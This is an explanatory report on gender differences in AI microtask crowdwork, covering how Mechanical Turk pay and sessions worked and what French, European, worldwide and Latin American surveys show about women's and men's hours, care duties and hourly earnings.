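# Gender Differences in Crowdwork: Session Length, Care Duties and Pay in Microtask Work for AI

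## What is microtask work for AI, and how is it paid?

Microtask work is paid online work done in very small pieces. A company that is building a voice assistant or an image recogniser splits a large job into thousands of microtasks, such as labelling one photograph or reading one sentence aloud. The company, called the requester, posts them on a microtask platform, a website that offers the tasks to anyone who has signed up and passes on the money. Each task takes seconds to minutes and earns a fixed sum, often a few cents. Many researchers call this crowdwork because the job goes out to a crowd of strangers. The best-known platform, Amazon Mechanical Turk, opened in 2005 and closed on 30 September 2026.

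In principle, a worker can log in at any hour and stay as long as she likes, but men and women seem to use that freedom differently. Tubaro, Coville and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden inequalities*, surveyed about 900 workers on a French platform in 2018. Women and men spent about the same total time on microtasks each week, but far more of the women logged in every day. On Mechanical Turk, in data from 2015 to 2017, women also earned less per hour than men. Whether the difference in work patterns helps explain the difference in hourly earnings depends on how the pay works.

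### One task, from posting to payment

A requester on Mechanical Turk who wanted to know which of 1,000 photographs showed a dog would post them as 1,000 separate tasks under one heading and set a reward and a time limit. The requester could also restrict the tasks to certain workers, such as those with more than 95 percent of their past work approved. Workers saw the tasks as an entry in a long list, with a short description, the requester's name, the reward and the deadline.

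Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020) report in *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator* that clients paid one or two cents per image for a simple classification. Drawing a rectangle around a dog cost them slightly more, but under ten cents, and marking every pixel that belongs to the dog cost a few dollars. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon took a 20 percent cut, according to the campaign group Eko.

When a worker clicked "Accept & Work", a timer started. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* explained that if time ran out, the task went back on the list for others. She could also return the task unfinished, which did not harm her rating, but she was not paid for the time she had spent on it. To complete the task, she chose "dog" or "other" and submitted the answer, and the next photograph appeared.

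The requester then received the label, the time the worker had taken and her worker ID, and had 30 days to approve or reject the work. If the requester did neither, the system approved the work automatically. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026) repeated this rule for the last tasks on the site. Workers were not paid for rejected work. Amazon did not rule on disputes, so a worker who thought a rejection unfair could only write to the requester. Payment for approved work went into her Mechanical Turk account, and she could then transfer it to a bank account or an Amazon gift card. New workers had to wait through an initial holding period of at least ten days before they could transfer their earnings.

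### What the tasks do for an AI system

The dog labels are training data for supervised learning, which was the most widely used kind of machine learning when Tubaro and colleagues wrote in 2020. In supervised learning, a program receives many inputs paired with their correct answers, here photographs and their labels, and builds a rule that it can apply to photographs without labels. Wrong labels make the rule less accurate, so a requester may pay several workers to label the same image.

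Other workers create the data. In the French study, some recorded themselves asking a virtual assistant about the weather in five different ways. Workers often had little idea what their tasks were for. One unemployed 25-year-old, who was told to circle the tomatoes in pictures of salads, could only guess that it was useful to someone.

Some tasks are done after the AI system has gone on sale. One transcriber spent six months listening to recordings of people talking to a voice assistant and correcting errors in the automatic transcripts. Most of the recordings were 3 to 15 seconds long. In other cases, a person does work that the customer believes a machine is doing. As of May 2019, humans placed up to a quarter of the calls from Duplex, Google's restaurant-booking assistant.

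Chatbots created a large new demand for ratings. *Feeding the machine* describes the method behind ChatGPT, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Contractors rate the chatbot's answers, and a second model learns from those ratings to predict which answers people will like. The chatbot is then trained further, with rewards for answers that the second model predicts people will rate favourably. Rating became harder as chatbots improved. Judging medical advice, for example, takes medical training, which an anonymous crowd working for cents cannot be relied on to have.

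### How it differs from freelancing and from driving

Microtask workers need only an internet connection, whereas app-based taxi drivers and couriers have to be in a particular place at a particular time. Microtask workers may therefore be competing with people in many other countries, which drives down pay.

Online freelancers also work remotely, but a client chooses an identified designer or translator and hands over a whole project. A microtask goes to whoever accepts it, and one worker can replace another halfway through a set. Fairwork (2025), a project that rates working conditions on platforms, distinguishes the two by length and skill. Microtasks take seconds or minutes, while freelance jobs are longer and more specialised. The categories overlap, since some microtask platforms also list translations and some freelance sites list simple, badly paid jobs. The distinction still matters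 for studying pay gaps, because a client who picks a freelancer will often know whether she is a woman.

### Working out an hourly rate

Microtask platforms pay by the piece, so researchers have to calculate pay per hour themselves. Adams-Prassl, Hara and colleagues (2023), in *The Gender Wage Gap in an Online Labour Market*, whose study of Mechanical Turk is the most detailed on the subject, use the simplest formula available:

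effective hourly pay = payment for the task ÷ (time of submission − time of acceptance)

If a task pays ten cents and takes two minutes, effective hourly pay is $3.00. If a child calls and the worker leaves the screen for 30 seconds mid-task, the recorded time rises to two and a half minutes and her effective hourly pay falls to $2.40. If she had submitted the task before getting up, the formula would still give $3.00, although her earnings for the evening would be the same.

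The timer counts pauses during a task as working time, which makes the worker look slow, but it leaves out pauses between tasks. Adams-Prassl and colleagues acknowledge the problem with pauses during tasks, but point out that the average task in their data took two minutes, which leaves little room for long absences. Some workers also accept several tasks at once, so that nobody else can take them, and then do them one by one. This inflates the recorded times because the timer for each waiting task runs while the worker does another.

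In *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017) compared several ways of counting working time, using the records of 2,676 workers collected between September 2014 and January 2017. With each task timed separately, the median worker earned $1.77 an hour. Merging overlapping tasks raised the figure to $2.11, and also counting gaps of up to a minute between tasks as working time lowered it to $1.99. By any of these methods, the typical worker earned about two dollars an hour, when the US federal minimum wage was $7.25. Only about 4 percent of the workers averaged more than that. All 2,676 workers had chosen to install a browser plug-in that displayed hourly rates, so they were not a random sample. Adams-Prassl and colleagues used data from the same plug-in.

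To study breaks as well as speed, researchers group tasks into work sessions. Adams-Prassl and colleagues define a session as a run of tasks with no more than ten minutes between finishing one and starting the next. A worker who submits a task at 8:14 p.m. and accepts another at 8:20 is still in the same session, but if she waits until 8:30, she starts a new one. The ten-minute limit is a convention, and a lower limit would make sessions look shorter.

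They also separate batch tasks from unit tasks. Batch tasks, such as the 1,000 photographs, are nearly identical, and one worker can do many in succession. A unit task, typically a survey, is one that each worker does only once. In the data, a task counts as a batch task if it pays less than 50 cents and the same worker did at least one other from the same set. About 98 percent of the tasks qualify. Batch tasks took just under two minutes on average, against 6.7 minutes for unit tasks. The distinction matters because an interruption may break the rhythm a worker gets into over many similar tasks, which is much less of a concern with a survey she fills in once.

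Advertised hourly pay is the payment divided by the duration that the requester states in the listing, so it doesn't depend on the worker's speed. A $1 survey listed as taking ten minutes has an advertised rate of $6 an hour, even for someone who needs fifteen minutes and so effectively earns $4 an hour. *The persistence of pay inequality* (Litman, Robinson and colleagues, 2020) uses this measure to test whether women choose worse-paid tasks, as opposed to doing the same tasks more slowly. Its data cover nearly 5 million research tasks, mostly short surveys and similar work, completed from January 2016 to June 2017, so they complement the plug-in records, which consist almost entirely of batch work.

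### Why the platforms look neutral between the sexes

A requester on Mechanical Turk saw a worker as a string of letters and numbers, without the name and face an ordinary employer sees. The requester also set the reward before anyone accepted the task, so a man and a woman who labelled the same photograph earned the same amount, such as two cents. Workers could not negotiate and got no raise for long service. They also got no premium for long hours. In many professions, someone who works twice as much earns more than twice as much, which disadvantages anyone who has to be home by five.

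Workers also chose their own hours and could work from home. For comparison, Adams-Prassl and colleagues cite research on Uber in the United States that found a pay gap of 4 to 7 percent between men and women. Men's greater experience accounted for 36 percent of that gap, and differences in where people drove for another 28 percent. Women may gain less experience as drivers partly because passengers harass them late at night, whereas Mechanical Turk workers have no passengers. Krystal Kauffman, a former worker on the platform, recalls in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026) that companies marketed such work to single parents and caregivers, among others.

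Microtask platforms appeal to economists because the possible causes of a pay gap are easier to separate there than in ordinary jobs. In ordinary jobs, women may face discrimination, work in different occupations, have fewer years of experience or avoid rigid hours, and researchers can seldom measure all of these for the same people. On a microtask platform, some of these causes are largely absent and the logs record others task by task. If women still earn less per hour, the reason is probably which tasks they take, how quickly they finish them, or what else is going on at home while they work. Both large studies found a gap, about 20 percent in Adams-Prassl and colleagues' data and 10.5 percent in Litman and colleagues'.

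Workers were not fully anonymous, since using Amazon's contact form to query a rejection revealed a worker's name and e-mail address to the requester. Adams-Prassl and colleagues write that requesters could not restrict tasks by gender in advance, but Litman and colleagues found a small share of tasks intended for one sex only. The gap remained after they excluded these tasks and any follow-up studies in which the requester might already have known which workers were women. Deliberate discrimination by requesters is therefore unlikely to be the main cause.

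### Which platforms supply the work now

Mechanical Turk once had more than 500,000 registered workers. It stopped accepting new customers in July 2026 and shut down two months later. Amazon's data-labelling services can no longer send work to its crowd. Its usefulness as a source of purely human answers was in doubt before the closure. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* mentions a 2023 study in which up to 46 percent of Mechanical Turk workers were using AI to do the tasks.

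Other crowd platforms work in broadly similar ways. Fairwork's 2025 ratings covered Clickworker, Microworkers, Appen, Remotasks and Prolific, which specialises in academic research. Fairwork gives each platform a single score out of ten for pay, conditions, contracts, management and worker representation. Prolific scored 5 and the other four scored 3 or less. Mechanical Turk scored 0 because Fairwork found no evidence that it met any of the ten standards. Outsourcing companies also supply this kind of work. A separate Fairwork report (2025) assessed one of them, Humans in the Loop, which provides data annotation and live monitoring for AI companies.

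The fastest growth is in firms that recruit professionals. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* describes start-ups that contract with lawyers, doctors and PhD holders to grade AI answers. Annualised AI-training revenue at one of them, Handshake, had risen from $550 million in January 2026 to nearly $1 billion. Its competitor Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them", 2026). The article describes a Mercor project in which a single task took several hours, far too long to count as a microtask.

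These newer platforms commonly quote an hourly rate. On 4 December 2026, the job board behind AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* listed 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate. For the typical kind of work open to US residents, the best-paying platform offered more than four times as much as the worst-paying one. Under an hourly rate, pay depends less directly on how fast someone works, although a platform's rules about working time can make speed matter again.

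Mechanical Turk no longer matters as a marketplace, but it is still a major source of evidence on men's and women's pay. Adams-Prassl and colleagues and Litman and colleagues both measured pay there, and no comparably detailed records have come from the newer firms. Tubaro and colleagues ran the French survey on FouleFactory, a Paris platform, since renamed Wirk, that recruits only residents of France. They asked respondents what times they logged in and did not have timestamps for each task.

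## When do women and men log in, and for how long?

Women logged in to FouleFactory more often than men but spent a similar total time on it each week, so Tubaro and colleagues conclude that women worked in shorter sessions. Nobody timed the sessions, so the evidence that they were shorter is much weaker than the evidence that women logged in more often. Tubaro and colleagues also found that mothers were more likely than fathers to work during office hours.

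### Who answered the questionnaire

In 2018 and 2019 the researchers posted a 127-question survey on FouleFactory as a paid task. They received 908 complete responses, 509 from women and 399 from men, and also paid about 70 of the respondents for interviews. The platform had some 50,000 registered workers, but the researchers estimated that only about 7,000 were active in a given month, so the sample was equal to roughly one in eight active workers.

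People who log in most often are the most likely to see a survey posted as a task, which can bias the results when the survey is about how often people log in. Casilli and Tubaro (2024), two of the researchers, write in *Temps, Genre et Micro-travail* ("Time, gender and microwork") that the French survey took several weeks to fill after an early rush of answers. That gave occasional users time to come across it. Frequent users are probably still over-represented, but less so than in a survey that fills in an afternoon.

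Few respondents were beginners. Three quarters had used the platform for more than a year, and Le Ludec (2019), another member of the team, notes that FouleFactory had had to close its registrations. Some people who could not fit the tasks around the rest of their lives had presumably given up before the survey began, so the results do not include their experience.

*Portraits of micro-workers* (Tubaro and Casilli, 2020) reports that two thirds of the women surveyed were between 25 and 44, about twice the share in the French population. Respondents earned an average of 22 euros a month from microtasks, though a few earned up to 2,000, sometimes by combining several platforms. Nearly 23 percent lived on less than half the median French income, compared with 8 percent of the population. The platform supported the survey with money and logistical help, and the trade union Force Ouvrière co-funded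 the wider project.

### Days of the week and times of day

In the table below, office hours are 9 a.m. to noon and 2 to 6 p.m., and the evening is 6 to 10 p.m. Respondents could name more than one period, so the shares for different times of day can add up to more than 100 percent.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Worked daily | 56% | 44% |
| Worked weekly, but not daily | 34% | 45% |
| Worked rarely | 10% | 12% |
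| Worked in office hours, with children | 71% | 57% |
| Worked in office hours, without children | 62% | 54% |
| Worked in the evening, with children | 42% | 47% |
| Worked in the evening, without children | 57% | 56% |

The gap in daily work is 12 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6.5 points either way. It is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the true figure could be as low as 5 points or as high as 18. The habits of women and men also overlap a great deal. If one woman and one man were drawn at random from the sample, the woman would report working more often in 35 percent of draws, the man would in 24 percent, and both would give the same answer in 41 percent.

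Women and men had the same weekly pattern, working slightly more on Mondays and slightly less on Sundays. They differed in the time of day they worked, and this difference was related to having children. About half of all respondents preferred one particular period, most often the evening. Mothers were less likely to work then (42 percent) than women without children (57 percent). Tubaro and colleagues suggest that this is because children are back from school or daycare by 6 p.m. Among people without children, women and men were almost equally likely to work in the evening.

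The published significance tests compare mothers, fathers, and women and men without children all at once, so they can show that the time of day varies among the four groups but not which groups differ. A separate calculation from the published counts shows that the 14-point gap between mothers and fathers in office hours is too large to attribute to chance. The five-point gap in the evening could be due to chance, since the sample contained only 283 mothers and 158 fathers. The survey is therefore good evidence that mothers worked during the day more often than fathers, but weak evidence that fathers worked more in the evening.

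The "with children" group includes anyone who has children, whatever their age, and about a fifth of these parents had no child under 18 living with them. The contrast between parents and others might have been sharper if the group had included only people with minors at home.

### From equal hours to shorter sessions

The researchers infer session length from log-ins, as in this invented example. Claire and Marc each spend seven hours a week on microtasks. Claire works every day, averaging one hour a day, while Marc works on Monday, Wednesday and Saturday, averaging two hours and twenty minutes on each of those days. If each works in one unbroken session a day, these daily averages are also their average session lengths.

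The condition in that last sentence is doing a lot of work. In general,

average session length = weekly time ÷ (days worked × sessions per day)

Marc may get up every twenty minutes to see to dinner or answer the phone. He then has seven sessions on each of his three days, 21 in the week, each much shorter than Claire's unbroken hour. Ruling this out would require knowing how many separate sessions people had on the days they worked, which Tubaro and colleagues do not report. Their top category was daily work, which includes people who log in once a day and people who log in ten times. When Casilli and Tubaro later let European workers answer "several times a day", 60 percent chose it and only 15 percent chose "once a day".

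Comparing Claire with Marc also exaggerates the contrast, because many men worked daily and many women did not. If daily workers were active seven days a week, weekly workers two days, and those who worked rarely one day a fortnight, women averaged about 4.6 working days a week and men about 4.0. If both groups also spent seven hours a week on tasks, women worked about 90 minutes per working day and men about 105. These assumptions are crude, but they imply a difference of about 15 percent, while the ratio between Marc and Claire is more than two to one.

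The difference is that small only if women and men worked very nearly the same weekly hours. The researchers don't give weekly totals. They say only that weekly time "does not differ significantly" between women and men, whether or not they had children. Chance could have produced a non-significant difference, but the difference could also be real. If women worked 15 percent longer per week, the two groups would have spent the same time on tasks per working day. A gap of that size could easily be non-significant in a survey of 900 people if a few respondents worked very long hours, and the lopsided distribution of earnings suggests that a few did.

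Tubaro and colleagues write that women with children log in more often and for shorter periods. Their published figures break down the time of day people worked by whether they had children, but give the frequency of work only for all women and all men. Mothers may well account for most of the extra daily work, but women without children could also account for a good part of it, and in that case childcare would not be the reason.

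### What workers said in the interviews

The interviews provide the direct evidence on duration. Men often described fairly long stretches of microtask work, for example from the end of the working day until dinner, or from dinner until bedtime. Women more often described switching between microtasks and either their main job or housework, and using even very short breaks for a task or two.

One of them, A., is a 50-year-old engineer raising three children alone. She earns 80 to 100 euros a month on several platforms, around four times the survey average, and is always "watching out for tasks to do". She often works after dinner in front of the television, sometimes in her lunch break, and occasionally during office hours. She chooses tasks by pay, expected length and how interesting they look.

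L., who is 40, trained as an accountant and has been without a permanent job since 2008. She lives on short-term and part-time work, including freelance accounting and selling lingerie online. She spends "the whole day in front of the screen", looking for buyers and new microtasks at the same time. She may stay logged in from morning to night but do paid work in bursts of a few minutes. Under the ten-minute rule that Adams-Prassl and colleagues apply to Mechanical Turk, that single log-in would count as many work sessions.

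These accounts make the inference from the survey more believable, because they fit its figures and come from people who had no reason to shape their answers to a theory about session length. But Tubaro and colleagues do not say how many men described long stretches or how many women described switching, and they do not describe any man's day in comparable detail. People may also misremember how often they were interrupted. A man who got up three times between dinner and bedtime may remember the evening as one long stretch, and a woman who was listening for a child the whole time may remember it as broken even if she never left the screen.

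### The second and third shift

The researchers begin their explanation with housework. The term "second shift", from Arlie Hochschild and Anne Machung's 1989 book of that name, refers to the unpaid housework and childcare that employed mothers do when they get home from their paid job. Fathers in these households do some of this work too, but mothers do most of it. Tubaro and colleagues call microtask work a "third shift" when it comes on top of a paid job and the second shift.

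Women in the survey spent about two and a half hours a day on housework and childcare, and men about an hour and twenty minutes. The 70-minute difference is close to the 78 minutes researchers found in the French population in 2010, so microtask workers seem typical in this respect. The difference depends strongly on the number of children, as the daily averages in minutes show.

| | Women | Men | Gap |
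|---|---|---|---|
| No children | 86.5 | 63.5 | 23 |
| One or two children | 211.8 | 114.7 | 97 |
| Three or more children | 279.3 | 114.8 | 165 |

A third child made no difference to the time fathers spent, but mothers with three or more children spent 68 more minutes a day than mothers with one or two. Their total was over four and a half hours, more than half a normal working day.

The article gives two figures for the gap between women and men without children, 23 minutes in the table and 12 minutes in the text, where it is described as negligible. The figures may rest on different definitions. The table's averages fit the overall averages only if "no children" means no minors at home, which would include parents of grown-up children. The text may refer to people who never had children. Either way, the gap is small compared with the gap among parents.

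Across the whole sample, women did 70 minutes more unpaid work a day than men, or about eight hours a week, and still spent about the same time on microtasks, so they must have had less time for something else. Some of that time came from paid employment, as 32 percent of women with another job worked part-time, compared with 11 percent of men. Some came from leisure, as with A., who does tasks while she watches television.

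M., a 30-year-old woman, described how she fits microtasks around her job and housework. She had left a retail job she liked to follow her husband, and had settled for short-term, less qualified work to help with a tight family budget. She starts on microtasks as soon as she gets home from that job, then does some housework and returns to the tasks later in the evening. She calls her microtask earnings "pocket money".

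Fragmented working time means paid work that other demands split into many short spells. M.'s evening may fit this description only partly. Housework splits it into two blocks, but each may be as long as the stretches that men described before or after dinner. If so, she has more sessions than a man who works only after dinner, but hers are not short. The amount of housework a person does doesn't show how it is spread over the day. Three hours of chores in one go leave the rest of the day uninterrupted, while ten-minute interruptions can break up an evening even if they add up to only one hour. The questionnaire measured the total, so the claim that women's free time is more broken up rests on the interviews.

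It is hard to say how many women worked three shifts. Most respondents of both sexes had another job (61 percent of women and 68 percent of men), and 46 percent of women and 30 percent of men lived with a child under 18. The researchers do not report how many women had both, but based on the published shares, it could be anywhere between about 7 and 46 percent. For the 39 percent of women without another job, microtasks were at most a second shift. The researchers also accept that some men, especially fathers, work a third shift.

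A simpler explanation for the difference in office-hours work may be that more women were free during the day. Together, the figures on employment and part-time work imply that 42 percent of women and 60 percent of men had a full-time job besides the platform. Someone with a full-time job usually cannot label photographs at ten in the morning, though A. sometimes does. This explanation overlaps with the one based on childcare, since childcare is often the reason women work part-time, but the two lead to different expectations about session length. A mother who is at home while her children are at school may have the longest quiet stretch of anyone in the sample. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have to compare the log-ins of mothers and fathers who both work full-time. They report such a comparison for housework, where the gap narrows but does not close when both parents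 have jobs, but not for log-ins.

Short sessions could affect pay for reasons unrelated to working speed. A worker with ten spare minutes can do the task at the top of the list but has no time to look for a better-paid one, share information with other workers or ask for advice. Tubaro and colleagues suggest this as one possible cause of women's lower hourly pay on Mechanical Turk, which others have measured, though they say they are speculating. They do not compare women's and men's hourly earnings on FouleFactory, so the French study cannot show whether shorter or more frequent sessions reduced anyone's earnings.

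### Why they do the work

Each respondent picked three reasons for doing microtasks. The most common for both sexes was "I need money", chosen by 90 percent of women and 82 percent of men (rounded down to 80 in the article's text). Men were more likely than women to say that they did the tasks for leisure (49 percent against 37 percent) or that the tasks kept them busy (60 percent against 47 percent). Women were more likely than men to say that they preferred to work from home (41 percent against 29 percent).

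Tubaro and colleagues read this as a sign that women take a more practical view of the work and men a more playful one. Their reading has some merit, but the format of the question exaggerates the difference. Respondents could choose only three reasons, so those who chose money or working at home had fewer choices left for leisure. A woman who enjoys the tasks, needs the money, likes being at home and wants to choose her own hours has to leave one of these out. Some of the difference in leisure therefore follows from the differences in money and working at home.

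Women and men were about equally likely to value choosing their schedule (66 and 63 percent) and to say that they could work only from home (12 and 11 percent). If childcare tied many women to the house, one would expect a clear difference in the share who said they could work only from home. The answers do not rule out such constraints, because a respondent who was unable to work elsewhere might have ranked three other reasons higher. But they fit better with women choosing to work from home because it suits the rest of their day than with women having no alternative.

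The answer "I need money" also doesn't show how badly a person needs it. M., with her pocket money, and an unemployed worker who is behind on the rent could both tick that box.

### Education and contacts in technology

Women's overall levels of education did not differ significantly from men's, so being less qualified for other work does not explain why women logged in more often. In the 2022 article, 44 percent of all respondents had at least a bachelor's degree, about twice the share among French people of similar age. Tubaro and Casilli give 66.5 percent from the same survey, so the exact share is uncertain, but the respondents were clearly well educated. Women rated their basic computer skills about as highly as men did. For search engines, 77 percent of women gave themselves the top mark, compared with 69 percent of men.

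The women and men had studied different subjects. A third of the men had studied engineering, compared with 7 percent of the women, while 40 percent of the women had studied business or economics, compared with 28 percent of the men. The shares were close in mathematics and the natural sciences, at 8 percent of women and 11 percent of men.

The researchers also asked whether respondents knew people who could give them advice or help them get better work. For each of 48 occupations, from lawyer to truck driver, respondents said whether they knew someone in it and whether that person was a man or a woman. They could name only one contact per occupation. Women knew people in 14.8 of the occupations on average and men in 16.1, a difference that could be due to chance. In the eight digital technology occupations, such as software developer, data scientist and computer technician, women had contacts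 in 1.72 on average and men in 2.65, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Both women and men named mostly men as their contacts in technology. Women made up 21 percent of these contacts, close to their 23 percent share of France's digital workforce in 2017. They made up 26 percent of the contacts that women named and 16 percent of those that men named. People tend to know others of their own sex, which gives men more contacts in technology because few women work there.

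Tubaro and colleagues conclude that women are less able to turn microtask experience into a career in technology. The figures on contacts are solid, but the conclusion goes well beyond them. Engineers know other engineers, so the men's contacts may result from what they studied, and their studies would help them get a technology job even without the contacts. The researchers did not follow anyone over time to see who moved on to better work. It is also unclear how much a friend in data science helps with microtasks themselves. Other microtask workers are probably more useful for finding out which requesters pay well, but the researchers did not count them in the survey.

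The researchers see the same pattern in today's microtasks as in the calculations that many women did by hand for astronomers, statisticians and engineers in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Even women with degrees had the rank of assistants then, and employers justified their low pay by saying that women were naturally suited to careful, repetitive work. The comparison is suggestive, particularly for well-educated women who label images for a few cents, but a survey from a single period cannot test it.

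### One platform, one country and people's own accounts

FouleFactory's workers are not typical of microtask workers worldwide. According to Le Ludec, French workers are less present on international platforms such as Mechanical Turk, partly because of the language. Some French speakers told Tubaro and Casilli that they avoided platforms whose home page was only in English. A French-language site with low earnings may attract people who want a small supplement to their income and leave out those who work long hours for foreign clients. Women made up 56 percent of the French sample but about a third of the workers in a worldwide survey by the International Labour Organization.

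The platform may also have influenced when people worked. FouleFactory helps French companies design their tasks, then publishes the tasks on its own list. If these appear mostly during the companies' office hours, a worker who can check the site during the day has a better choice of tasks than one who logs in at 9 p.m. Frequent log-ins may then be a way of catching tasks before others take them. Casilli and Tubaro propose this explanation for the daytime work they found among European workers in 2024. It could also apply to France in 2018, in which case some women checked the site often to catch tasks, not because somebody kept interrupting them.

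All the figures on time depend on what people remembered and were willing to report. Broad categories such as "daily" and "weekly" are fairly reliable, since most people know whether they do something every day. Estimates of minutes spent on housework are much less reliable. People who do several things at once have trouble dividing their time between activities, and A. could reasonably count an evening of television and microtasks as leisure, work or both. If women and men judge such mixed time differently, the comparison of their weekly hours is also less reliable. Platform records avoid this problem, and the Mechanical Turk data include the breaks between tasks, but they cover a different group of workers.

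The French survey also dates from 2018, before the pandemic brought a rush of new workers to online platforms and before chatbots changed the tasks. When Casilli and Tubaro surveyed workers in nine European countries in 2024, they expected women's time to be more fragmented than men's but found a negligible difference. However, that survey covered a different platform and younger people, fewer of whom had children.

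## Do other countries show the same pattern, and who depends on the income?

Surveys from other countries repeat only part of the French pattern. In the largest, women did a larger share of their microtask work in the daytime than men did, much as French mothers did compared with fathers. But they worked fewer hours a week than men and were less likely to work almost every day, whereas in France women were the more frequent users. Across the surveys, women and men differed less consistently in how much they relied on the income than an early study of Mechanical Turk suggested.

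### Where women are numerous

The largest survey comes from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour. Its two rounds covered 3,500 workers in 75 countries (Berg, Furrer and colleagues, 2018, *Digital labour platforms and the future of work*). In 2015 the ILO recruited people on Mechanical Turk and CrowdFlower, a similar platform. In 2017 it added Clickworker, Microworkers and Prolific, and kept 2,350 usable responses. It posted the questionnaire as a paid task at different times of day and accepted whoever took it first.

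Nobody has a list of all microtask workers, so the ILO could not draw a random sample. In 2017 it collected between 355 and 556 responses per platform, regardless of the platform's size. On Mechanical Turk it deliberately sought Indian workers, who made up 52 percent of its respondents there but only about 18 percent of the platform's workforce. The worldwide averages therefore depend partly on how many people the ILO recruited from each platform and country.

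*Digital Economy* (Rani, 2019), a presentation of the same data, reports that women made up 37 percent of the 2017 sample. In developing countries, only one worker in five was a woman. The numbers of men and women were about equal on Clickworker, where most respondents were European, and on Prolific, where most were British or American. Among US workers on Mechanical Turk, women made up 48 percent in 2015 and a smaller share in 2017.

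The main source for Europe is COLLEEM, a European Commission survey of internet users that covered 14 countries in 2017 and 16 in 2018. It includes every kind of platform work, from labelling images to delivering meals. *Assessing gender inequality in digital labour platforms in Europe* (Rodríguez-Modroño, Pesole and López-Igual, 2022) compares women and men using the survey's 38,878 responses. Women made up 38 percent of all platform workers and 41 percent of microtask workers, but only 32 percent in transport and delivery and 24 percent in software development.

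The share of women was highest in southern Europe and the Netherlands and lowest in the Nordic and eastern countries. Rodríguez-Modroño and colleagues note that relatively few women have traditionally had jobs in Spain and Italy, that wages are low in Portugal, and that many Dutch women work part-time. Platforms may attract women where the ordinary labour market offers them less, but the 16 countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove this.

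The newest figures come from an ILO survey of 1,153 online workers in 21 Latin American countries, carried out between December 2023 and March 2024. Arancibia, Cravo and Pesole (2026) analyse it by sex in *Mujeres en la economía de plataformas* ("Women in the platform economy"). Women made up 43.6 percent of respondents. The 2017 figure was one in five, but the newer survey also covers freelance sites such as Upwork and Workana, so the difference doesn't show that women's share has grown.

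### Hours and days

The table shows how much women and men in the two ILO surveys worked. The worldwide figures for men are calculated from those for women and for the whole sample.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide, 2017: average hours a week | 22.4 | about 26 |
| Worldwide, 2017: worked six or seven days a week | 46% | about 56% |
| Latin America, 2023–24: median hours a week | 16 | 25 |
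| Latin America, 2023–24: worked six or seven days a week | 31% | 38% |

In both surveys, men worked longer hours than women and were more likely to work nearly every day, but the French survey found neither difference.

Part of the contrast may come from the platforms people used. The French researchers compared women and men on a single site, while the worldwide figures mix five. Workers on Prolific, about half of them women, averaged 4.5 hours a week on the platform. On CrowdFlower, where men outnumbered women, the average was 36.8 hours. Women could therefore average fewer hours than men overall even if both worked the same hours on each platform.

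The Latin American gap is harder to explain this way. Men worked longer hours than women among people with a full-time job elsewhere, people with a part-time job, people looking for a job, and people who worked only on platforms and wanted no other work. On microtask platforms alone, the median woman completed 13 tasks a month and the median man 40. Task counts are a crude measure, since 13 long tasks may take more time than 40 short ones, but the gap is in the same direction as the gap in hours.

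The Latin American figures may also support the idea that women work in shorter spells, though the evidence differs from the French evidence. The median woman worked 36 percent fewer hours than the median man, but the share of women working six or seven days a week was only seven percentage points lower than the share of men. Unless the remaining women worked far fewer days than the remaining men, women must also have worked fewer hours per working day. Arancibia and colleagues don't publish the full distribution of days, and eight hours a week of freelance translation differs from eight hours a week of labelling. Neither ILO survey recorded work sessions.

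In Europe the differences were smaller. Rodríguez-Modroño and colleagues found more women than men among those working few hours a week. About 44 percent of all platform workers did less than ten hours a week, with little variation between types of work. Night work (68 percent) and weekend work (72 percent) were common for both sexes, although women worked slightly more at weekends. Women also reported somewhat less freedom to change their work speed.

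The worldwide survey also covered unpaid time, such as looking for tasks, taking qualification tests and doing work that the requester rejected. According to Rani, women spent 16.3 paid and 6.4 unpaid hours a week, or about 24 unpaid minutes for every paid hour. The figures for the whole sample imply about 18 minutes for men. If workers have to search for tasks each time they log in, shorter visits by women would produce this kind of difference. It could also arise if women and men used a different mix of platforms, since unpaid time ranged from 14 minutes per paid hour on Prolific to 27 on Clickworker.

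### Hourly pay outside the Mechanical Turk logs

The ILO calculated hourly pay from the earnings and hours that workers recalled, including unpaid time. In 2015 women averaged 18 to 38 percent less than men, depending on the platform. After controlling for education, experience and region, the researchers found a statistically significant gap only among US workers on Mechanical Turk, where it fell from 18 to 11 percent.

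The 2017 results were more mixed. Women earned more than men on Microworkers and about the same on Clickworker. Rani attributes this largely to women's higher qualifications and to better-paid tasks in some regions. On the other platforms women earned 5 to 18 percent less, but after similar adjustments most of these gaps were not statistically significant; the exception was Prolific. Each platform's sample had only a few hundred workers and earnings were very uneven, so a real gap of 10 percent could easily have gone undetected.

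In Latin America the median woman earned $2.20 an hour, 24 percent less than the median man's $2.90. Arancibia and colleagues warn that this comparison does not account for education or the kind of work. The COLLEEM survey offers weak evidence that women earn more than men on microtask platforms, but only 693 people, across all kinds of platform work, gave usable answers about pay. These surveys neither confirm nor rule out that the gap on Mechanical Turk exists elsewhere.

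### Mothers of young children

About 21 percent of the women in the 2017 survey had a child under six. The share ranged from 15 percent in North America to 42 percent in Latin America and the Caribbean. These mothers spent 19.7 hours a week on microtasks, almost three hours less than women overall. The table compares their working times with those of the whole sample, which includes the mothers.

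| | Women with a child under six | All workers |
|---|---|---|
| Worked six or seven days a week | about 40% | 52% |
| Worked in the evening (6 to 10 p.m.) | 65% | 68% |
| Worked at night (10 p.m. to 5 a.m.) | 36% | 43% |
| Worked over two hours at night, more than 15 days a month | 14% | 18% |

The shares of women imply that only about 180 respondents were mothers of young children, so the figures in the first column have a margin of error of roughly seven points. The three-point difference in evening work could easily be due to chance. In France, by contrast, mothers were clearly less likely than other women to work in the evening.

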